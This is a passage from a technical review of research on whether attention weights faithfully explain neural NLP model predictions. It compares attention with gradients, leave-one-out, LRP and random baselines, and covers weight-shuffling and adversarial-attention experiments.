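Jain and Wallace replied that such noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. But those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Noise also would not explain why attention agreed so much better with leave-one-out in the averaging model, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, gradients and leave-one-out both measure changes in the same output, so they may rank even the unimportant words alike. Attention could still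 agree with them about the few words that matter most. Jain and Wallace left this possibility open because they saw no clear way to decide how many words to compare.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested how well the other measures agree with each other. They compared attention with LIME and four methods that trace the output back through the network, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. The average tau was 0.27 among the other measures and 0.17 between them and attention.

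The averages combine models with very different results. In a recurrent network like Jain and Wallace's, the other methods had an average tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the figures were 0.11 and 0.17, using attention rollout instead of raw weights. Two of the other methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, had a tau of 0.87 with each other on film-review sentences in the recurrent network, but only 0.05 in DistilBERT.

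Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement with another method can't show how good an explanation is unless the correct ranking is known. Several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, for example, neither may matter more than the other. Their results for the recurrent network still fit Jain and Wallace's, because attention agreed less with the other methods than those methods did with each other. In DistilBERT, treating disagreement as evidence against a method would count against every method they tried.

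Attention also contributed little to the accuracy of their recurrent models. When they trained versions that gave every word the same weight, accuracy changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points on any dataset. DistilBERT lost 18 points on one task under the same restriction. Low correlations found in a model that works about as well without learned weights may not hold for one that depends on them.

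### The case for gradients, and where gradients fail

In most papers in the debate, the goal of an explanation was to show a developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Bastings and Filippova argued that input saliency methods, which include gradients and leave-one-out, are designed for this and usually take account of the whole computation from input to output. If researchers judge attention by how well it matches gradients, a developer could simply use the gradients. Computing them takes one line of code in common software and one backward pass through the network, so convenience is a weak argument for attention. They still saw good reasons to study what attention does inside a model, and thought it might help users with other goals.

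A gradient can be used to measure two different things. The length of the gradient vector for a word measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's vector changed. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector estimates how much the word contributed to the output. For example, if the output is 5 times an input, and that input is 0, the output is sensitive to the input but the input has contributed nothing.

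Gradient times input fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the method calculates a contribution of 0, even though the input produced the output. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

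To test such methods, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built models whose reasons they knew. They added examples to the training data in which made-up tokens determined the label, either a single token or a combination such as two tokens in a certain order. The trained models then labelled almost every test text containing these tokens correctly, while models without that training scored 50%, the same as guessing. The made-up tokens therefore had to be the most important ones. On film-review sentences, the methods ranked them at the top this often:

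| Model and planted rule | Gradient times input | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one token | 100% | 95% |
| Recurrent, ordered pair | 92% | 51% |
| BERT, one token | 29% | 99% |
| BERT, ordered pair | 31% | 100% |

For pairs of planted tokens, the figure is the share of the two top-ranked tokens that were planted. Gradient length measures only sensitivity, yet it was the best method for BERT. The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. When a single token was planted in whole reviews, the method found it for BERT 99% of the time with a mask token as the baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding.

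These results partly support Jain and Wallace's choice of reference, since they used a form of gradient times input on recurrent networks. But on whole reviews, the success rate of gradient times input with recurrent networks fell to 35% for one of the two-token rules, so it can't serve as a general standard. Bastings and colleagues also tested only simple rules about particular tokens, and a method that finds those may miss a more complicated reason.

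### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

Leave-one-out requires a separate run of the model for every token. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs less computation. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the input tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LRP gives the same results as leave-one-out.

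They began with a network that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. One rule for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits the credit equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they receive 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any input to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero.

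In BERT, they measured the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores. This measure compares the scores themselves instead of their order. On SST, the correlation was −0.05 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for attention rollout. Rollout had done far better in Abnar and Zuidema's test on a small grammar model. An LRP variant that passes credit through both the attention weights and the value vectors reached 0.22. Another, which treats the weights as constants and passes all the credit through the value vectors, reached 0.52. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two variants were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

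Leave-one-out did poorly in a different test. You et al. removed words cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and scored each method by the gap between the two outcomes. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14 and the better LRP variant scored 6.75, probably because long reviews, like the European case descriptions, are repetitive. A method can therefore differ from leave-one-out and be better at identifying the words that matter together.

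### Attention and gradients against random words

More recent studies avoid the need for a reference ranking by asking whether an explanation picks better words than chance. This is the comparison missing from the deletion test of statute predictions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, applied it to seven openly available language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and calculated how much of the model's original score survived:

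$$\text{retention}=\frac{s_{\text{kept}}-s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{empty}}}$$

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. If attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words score 0.72 on their own, retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the words selected by attention have higher retention than 46 of these sets, the explanation's win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance should average about 50%.

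The table gives win rates in per cent, with attention first and gradients second. Attention here is the average over all layers and heads.

| Model | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) | e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61 / 56 | 44 / 43 | 64 / 30 | 71 / 49 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45 / 42 | 50 / 54 | 67 / 45 | 57 / 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53 / 42 | 71 / 69 | 86 / 84 | 56 / 44 |
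| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 / 46 | 53 / 47 | 85 / 97 | 48 / 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68 / 55 | 95 / 91 | 77 / 54 | 62 / 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 / 47 | 84 / 78 | 71 / 51 | 52 / 61 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62 / 41 | 85 / 70 | 64 / 55 | 49 / 39 |

Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 pairs, the opposite of what one would expect from Bastings and Filippova's argument. Before rounding, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, 14 of them for gradients. In several short reviews, the gradient method chose the opening "a" but not adjectives such as "gorgeous". Some of the 18 may be no worse than chance, though, because half are within five points of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty report margins of error as large as 5.5 points for other results.

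The result also depends on how the other 80% of the text is removed. Deleting it leaves a string of disconnected words, so Basu and Chakraborty ran a second version that replaced it with tokens from other examples. Attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs fell from 86% to 43%, while on long reviews it rose from 71% to 92%. For Qwen on sentence pairs it stayed at about 77%, which is stronger evidence because it held under both methods. The win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43% to 73% across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of a short review.

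On the sentence-pair task, how plausible an explanation looked to people was almost unrelated to how well it did against random words. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the chosen tokens overlapped with the words that people had marked as important. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was between −0.02 and 0.03. With roughly 350 to 490 examples for each comparison, they could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

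### Controlling how much text remains

Comparing an importance measure with random scores is fair only if both keep the same amount of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an earlier test did not ensure this. The test used each token's importance score as the probability of keeping that token, so methods that gave high scores to everything kept more text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores then looked more than twice as good as attention at preserving the output.

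Their correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a set target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words and preserve the order. They tested targets from 5% to 95% and summarised the results in two measures. Sufficiency is higher when keeping the high-scoring words preserves the output, and comprehensiveness is higher when removing them changes it. The attention scores come from the last layer only.

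| Model and measure | Attention | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B, sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.377 |

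Both methods beat random scores on sufficiency in all three models, but they were often no better on comprehensiveness. Attention did poorly on comprehensiveness in the smaller Llama model because of one of the five datasets, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. Without that dataset, attention averages 0.57 and random scores average 0.50.

Huang and Chan also found that the methods beat random scores only when the target was to keep more than about half of the text. They could not tell whether this was because the models needed the surrounding words to do the task or because the methods had ranked the most important words in the wrong order. Basu and Chakraborty kept only 20% of the text, so some of their low win rates may have the same cause.

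In another version of the test, Huang and Chan removed words but kept the attention weights from the original text, much as Jain and Wallace had held the weights fixed. This separates the effect of each word's content from the effect of any shift in attention. Several methods then consistently did better than attention, which suggests that the content of some words with large weights has little effect on the output.

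The choice of gradient method also matters in these models. *ICE* omitted integrated gradients for its larger models because the method needs a lot of memory. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, and it clearly beat random choices in all three sets of results. Gradient times input did so in only one. In the other two, it scored 8.69 against 8.56 for random choices and 1.69 against 1.49.

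## Changing the attention weights of a trained model

When attention disagrees with gradients or deletions, the comparison doesn't show which measure is wrong. Researchers can avoid that problem by replacing the attention weights a trained model computed for a text, keeping everything else in the model fixed, and recording how much the output changes. If a large weight on a word explains the output, moving that weight to another word should change the output.

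### Measuring the two changes

Jain and Wallace needed one number for the change in the output and another for the change in attention. For the output they used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between the old and new probabilities, ignoring signs:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\frac12\sum_i\left|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}\right|$$

If a classifier's probabilities change from 0.90 positive and 0.10 negative to 0.70 and 0.30, the total variation distance (TVD) is (0.20 + 0.20)/2, or 0.20. With two labels, TVD equals the size of the change in either label's probability.

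For attention they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two sets:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\frac12\,\text{KL}[\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha]+\frac12\,\text{KL}[\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha],\qquad \bar\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of p ln(p/q), where p is a token's weight in the first set and q its weight in the second. For example, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) average to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The KL divergence of each set from this average is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0, or 0.31, so the JSD, which is the mean of the two divergences, is also 0.31. The JSD is 0 when the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when they put weight on entirely different tokens.

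### Shuffling the weights and searching for new ones

In their first test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. They computed a new output after each shuffle, keeping the encoder's vectors unchanged, and took the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original output. For many texts the median was small, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight.

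Their second test was a deliberate search. For each text, they looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones that left the output almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(x,\alpha'),\hat y(x,\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The limit ε was 0.01 for classification. For question answering it was 0.05, because small differences over many possible answers can add up to a larger distance. The full search looked for several alternatives at once and pushed them to differ from one another.

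In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the model gave a film review containing "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights emphasised "waste". The search moved the emphasis to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that a reader shown a heatmap of the original weights would hold "waste" responsible for the prediction, while a reader shown the new weights would hold "was" responsible, and that both can't be right.

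The search often found alternatives with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. Texts whose weight was concentrated on one word were only slightly harder to manipulate.

The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output considerably, and the search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these notes indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction fails when the model stops attending to them. When the model had predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different weights. This difference makes sense because a note can contain a word that establishes the disease but rarely one that rules it out.

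Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models on four kinds of task, including paraphrase detection, and that the outputs again changed little.

### Erasing the most attended item

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen weights to zero and renormalised the others, dividing them by their new total so that they again added up to one. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the first and renormalising gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without renormalising, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and the final classifier would receive a kind of input that was absent from its training.

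Their models sorted questions into ten topics and predicted review ratings on five- or ten-point scales. The main model had two attention layers. The first combined words into sentence vectors, and the second combined these into a document vector. Serrano and Smith altered only the second layer. In each document, they erased the sentence with the largest weight, restored it, and then erased another sentence chosen at random.

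Neither erasure changed the predicted label in 89.6% of Yahoo questions, 87.7% of Yelp reviews, 87.1% of Amazon reviews and 84.2% of IMDB reviews. The documents averaged between four and sixteen sentences, so the most attended sentence was often a substantial part of the text.

The weights still gave some information about which sentences affected the output. On the Yahoo questions, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label when erasing a random sentence did not in 8.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. When erasing the random sentence had the larger effect on the output, its weight was usually close to the highest weight. But the two erasures often had nearly the same effect, even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher.

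Serrano and Smith suspected that other sentences often repeated the same information, as in the European legal cases, so they erased items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the label changed. The sooner the label changes, the smaller the set of items whose removal is enough to change it. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight.

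This gradient differs from the word gradients in Jain and Wallace's correlations. It reflects how the content at each position affects the prediction, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it found a smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as it found a larger one. Attention often did better than a random order, but in many models every ranking required removing a large share of the items before the label changed.

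Labels changed much sooner when an encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours than when a recurrent network read the whole text. They changed sooner still in models with no encoder, where attention was about as good as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many positions.

Serrano and Smith's test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's. Serrano and Smith asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to explain the output in terms of the input words, which also requires each vector to represent its own word. Attention could pass Serrano and Smith's test and still fail Jain and Wallace's, because the vector at "was" may hold information from "waste". Failing Serrano and Smith's test is more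 damaging, because a wrong ranking of the vectors can't be explained by a mismatch between vectors and words.

Label changes are a coarse measure, however. An erasure may lower the winning label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the label, even though the sentence mattered a great deal. Serrano and Smith also acknowledged that their method would not suit translation or text generation, where almost any change could alter the chosen word.

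### Are the weights free-standing parts?

Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but made two objections to the experiments with altered weights. First, a model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, and Jain and Wallace cut that connection. Second, they searched for new weights separately for every text, so no single model had to be able to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by training complete models to attend differently. Ju and colleagues (2021), whose argument Bibal and colleagues summarise, went further and called the manipulation meaningless, because a model with replaced weights is no longer a trained model.

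Jain and Wallace, who revised their paper after an online exchange with Wiegreffe and Pinter, concede part of this. They write that the alternative weights might be very unlikely under the attention module itself.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether the model could have reached the same answer with a different heatmap requires a model that actually produces that heatmap, and the search does not provide one. But to test whether a particular weight affected a particular output, it is reasonable to set that weight by hand, even to a value the model would never produce itself. Unnaturalness is also a poor explanation for the small effect of random shuffling. Unnatural weights would be more likely to disrupt the output than to preserve it, and shuffling, unlike the search, does not select weights that preserve it.

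Grimsley and colleagues (2020), also covered in Bibal and colleagues' survey, doubt that any such experiment can succeed. They argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. If they are right, this is at least as strong an objection to using heatmaps as it is to Jain and Wallace's tests.

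### Does a second explanation refute the first?

The second objection is that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a binary classifier reduces a whole text to one number. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings of 179 vectors lead to the same number.

A small example supports them. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the output is their weighted average. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) then give the same result:

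$$0.8\times0.9+0.1\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

$$0.1\times0.9+0.8\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

The two heatmaps have a JSD of 0.31 and highlight different tokens. If the model used the first set of weights, the first token supplied 0.72 of the 0.82 output, even though the second token could have supplied the same amount with different weights. Serrano and Smith's erasure confirms this, since removing the first token changes the renormalised weights to 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and lowers the output to 0.50, while removing the second lowers it only to 0.81. The first heatmap correctly showed which token contributed most to this calculation, yet Jain and Wallace's search would have counted the second set of weights as evidence against it.

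The search would find alternatives just as easily when the heatmap is worthless. If all three tokens have a score of 0.8, every set of weights gives 0.8, and erasing any token leaves the output unchanged. A heatmap that shades one token darkly shows a difference that had no effect on the output. The existence of an alternative can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to that inference is sound.

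Shuffling the weights can help to separate the two cases, but the median change in output may not distinguish them in a short text. With token scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, four of the six possible orders of the weights leave the output at 0.82 and two lower it to 0.26, so the median change is zero. In a 179-token review where only two tokens had high scores, most shuffles would move the large weights to low-scoring tokens and change the output. Small median changes on long texts therefore suggest that many positions were interchangeable, which fits Serrano and Smith's finding about recurrent encoders.

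Some of Jain and Wallace's examples resemble the case with two equally good tokens. In one, the question is where Sandra is, and "garden" occurs twice in the text, once as the place John travelled to and once as the place Sandra travelled to. The alternative weights emphasise a different occurrence from the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that this is unsurprising, because the encoder's vector at each occurrence still depends noticeably on the word at that position.

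Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that some users may be satisfied with one that is sufficient, but they would still want a model to highlight all the plausible explanations. They still claim that when different heatmaps fit the same prediction, nobody can conclude that the model made the prediction because it attended in one particular way. This is a reasonable warning about a heatmap on its own, but an erasure test can supply the missing evidence, as it does for the three tokens.

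### When altered weights damage performance

Most of these experiments used models that classify single texts. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues also altered the weights of models that compare two texts, answer questions or translate. The table shows how trained recurrent models scored when the researchers gave every position the same weight or shuffled the learned weights. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the two translation rows, which use BLEU.

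| Task | Normal score | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 83.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News (topics) | 96.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp (review ratings) | 66.7 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 61.1 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 63.4 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
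| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Accuracy on the sentence pairs fell to about 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. Translation almost stopped working. The small effects that Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, reported for single texts are therefore partly due to the tasks they chose.

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model computes the weights. When it classifies a single text, it scores each position using the vector at that position and parameters that are the same for every text. They show that attention then has the form of a gate, which strengthens or weakens each vector, and argue that gate values do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. When the model compares two texts, the weights also depend on the second text, and when it translates, they depend on what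 it has already written. For example, a model can't find the part of a news article relevant to a question if its weights don't depend on the question.

The results are clearer than the argument, because a gate can determine an output, so calling attention a gate does not show that its values are uninformative. A simpler explanation for the small effects would be that recurrent encoders and repetitive reviews leave similar information at many positions, so it matters little which of them the model attends to.

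The large drops in the other tasks show that the model depends on its attention weights as a whole, but a user of a heatmap wants to know which words mattered. The drops don't prove that attention explains individual predictions. Although random changes to the weights can ruin a model, Jain and Wallace's search still found carefully chosen changes that barely affected the output for particular sentence pairs and questions. For one sentence pair, the output changed by only 0.002.

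Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With shuffled weights, the model classified IMDB reviews correctly but had top words that people judged irrelevant in 74.5% of cases. For questions about short stories, this happened in only 14.5% of cases, because most of the model's answers were now wrong. So a heatmap of a review could become meaningless to readers even though the model could still classify reviews.

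### How much carries over to transformers

The finding that shuffling does little harm does not hold for transformers in general. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, performance fell substantially, even on single texts. A transformer depends on attention to move information between positions, whereas a recurrent encoder does this before its attention layer. The translation model's performance fell most when they shuffled the weights that connect the source sentence to the translation or those in the first layer of the part that produces the translation.

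Yet transformers can often do without attention weights specific to the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) took each head in BERT and two similar models, averaged its attention weights over many texts, and used that average for every input. Performance on six tasks fell by an average of 8% relative to the original scores, and by no more than 20%. Models that originally performed better lost more. Replacing the weights in only half of the heads made little difference. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could have compensated for some of the damage.

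The two results are compatible because averaging preserves a head's usual attention pattern, which shuffling removes. About 90% of the averaged heads mostly attended to the same position or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special markers. Much of what a heatmap shows may therefore be a pattern that the head would produce for almost any text, which does little to explain why the model gave this particular answer.

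The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the layer. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that removing attention from the top 30% of a language model's layers sometimes had little effect, while removing it from earlier layers as well did much more damage. A heatmap of the last layer can therefore show weights that had little effect on the answer.

More recent experiments have changed the weights of models that write text from left to right. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax, in every layer and head. This raised the weights on these tokens by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did better when the relevant text was close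 and worse when it was further away, so its overall performance barely changed. A larger Llama model did worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran it only twice.

They concluded that these tokens contribute through the content of their vectors and not through how much attention they receive. The result fits that view, but a null result from shuffling would be stronger evidence. The increase in weight was modest, and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions back.

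In a model with many layers, blocking all direct attention from one position to another can understate how much the first depends on the second. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a test on a model that answers questions about images. Preventing the answer's position from attending directly to the question in every text layer lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens between the question and the answer could still attend to the question in earlier layers and pass its content on. Applying Jain and Wallace's reasoning to that small drop could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the question hardly mattered.

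Researchers still commonly erase attention weights. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets weights to zero and renormalises the rest, as Serrano and Smith did, to estimate how much each step of a model's written reasoning contributes to what follows. The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation, because it ignores the information that later steps have already absorbed from the erased one. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cuts only the links between particular words in selected heads, by setting those links' attention scores to minus infinity before softmax. As a control, it repeats the cut 100 times in randomly chosen heads.

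## Retraining models to test what their attention shows

Replacing a trained model's attention weights by hand can't show whether any real model would produce the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models for the four experiments in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They used six of Jain and Wallace's tasks, each with two labels, and the same kind of recurrent network. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms.

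### Whether the task needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter began by training models with every attention weight fixed at the same value. They reasoned that if a network does as well without learned weights, there is no point in interpreting the weights on that task, and finding that changing them has little effect is not evidence against attention as an explanation. Fixing the weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, where the model looks for the diagnosis in hospital notes. F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, where the model classifies a patient's anaemia as chronic or acute, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. On AG News it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups as unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's predictions, and kept SST as a borderline case.

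This experiment tests whether a task requires attention, but a particular network may rely on its attention even when the task doesn't require it. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) set the weights of similar networks to equal values after training. F1 on 20 Newsgroups fell by 9.8 points, compared with 0.8 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with equal weights from the start. On Diabetes, every change they made to the trained weights reduced F1 to zero. The datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside may therefore still be useful for studying what a given network did.

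### How much attention varies by chance

Jain and Wallace had not measured how much attention weights differ between ordinary training runs, so it was hard to judge how unusual their alternative weights were. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights varied surprisingly little between these models on SST, but they varied widely on Diabetes notes for patients without the disease. This makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for those notes.

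This variation is also a problem for anyone who uses a heatmap to learn about the task. Two models can make the same prediction for a patient while their heatmaps highlight different words in the note. Each heatmap may be accurate for its own model, but retraining could produce a different one.

### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

For their next experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the recurrent network with a small one that processes each word without access to its neighbours. During both training and testing, they combined its outputs using weights supplied in advance. If attention picks out words that matter, the recurrent network's attention weights should help even this simple model, and an adversarial set should help just as much if it is a true alternative. The table gives the F1 scores.

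| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the ordinary network's weights were more useful than those the simple model learned for itself. On SST and IMDb, the adversarial weights were worse than equal weights.

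Anemia is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its notes are positive and that positive notes tend to contain a few telltale words, which makes the useful weights hard to replace. The adversarial weights were closer to the originals on Anemia, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. That gap is small given the large difference in results, so their explanation is probably incomplete. The scores on Anemia also had less room to fall. A model that answered "chronic" for every test note would have an F1 of 0.78, while answering "diabetes" every time would give only 0.33.

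The guide experiment shows that ordinary attention favours words that are informative on their own, but not that the recurrent network used them as isolated words. An adversarial network could attend to "was" because the network's vector at that position contains information from "waste". Its weights might then correctly show which vectors it combined, yet be useless to a model that sees only the word "was".

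### Training a second model to attend differently

The adversarial weights in the table came from the fourth experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second complete model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently, by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here ŷ and α are the predictions and attention weights, b marks the original model, and a marks the adversary. λ sets how strongly training rewards a difference in attention. One set of parameters now has to produce the attention weights for every text.

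With λ at 0.0008, the IMDb adversary had an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902, and a JSD of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Other settings gave these results:

| λ | IMDb F1 | IMDb JSD | Diabetes F1 | Diabetes JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.043 | 0.779 | 0.098 |
| 0.0001 | 0.907 | 0.027 | 0.781 | 0.385 |
| 0.0005 | 0.905 | 0.141 | 0.759 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
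| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.691 | 0.645 | 0.693 |

On IMDb, the adversary's attention could differ almost entirely from the original model's before its F1 dropped noticeably. On Diabetes, the adversary that supplied the attention weights for the guide experiment was already a weaker model, with its F1 down to 0.690.

These results support much of Jain and Wallace's argument. A complete, trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

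But they deny that the weights are arbitrary, since ordinary attention is a better guide for the simple model. They also think the earlier search exaggerated considerably, because it reached larger differences in attention with smaller changes in the predictions than any single trained adversary could. In one review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one token, while the trained adversary still gave several tokens more than 0.1 each. They argue that work offering attention only as a plausible explanation is unaffected.

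Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training but drew few conclusions from it. The adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. The experiment could therefore understate how many alternatives exist. They add that a high JSD could mean either a misleading heatmap or a second good one, and nobody can tell which without knowing which words are relevant to the text.

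In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked instead whether attention identifies the vectors that hold the most information about the output. They grouped vectors from many texts by the rank of their attention weights, then estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In recurrent networks with the type of attention that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, vectors with higher weights tended to be more informative. This remained true under adversarial training, but not when the weights were nearly equal.

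That result is compatible with adversarial weights being poor guides, because a recurrent network trained to attend to different positions can also learn to carry the information to those positions. But a vector can contain information about the output without the classifier ever using it, and averages over many texts don't show whether the heatmap for one text is right.

### Keeping each vector close to its word

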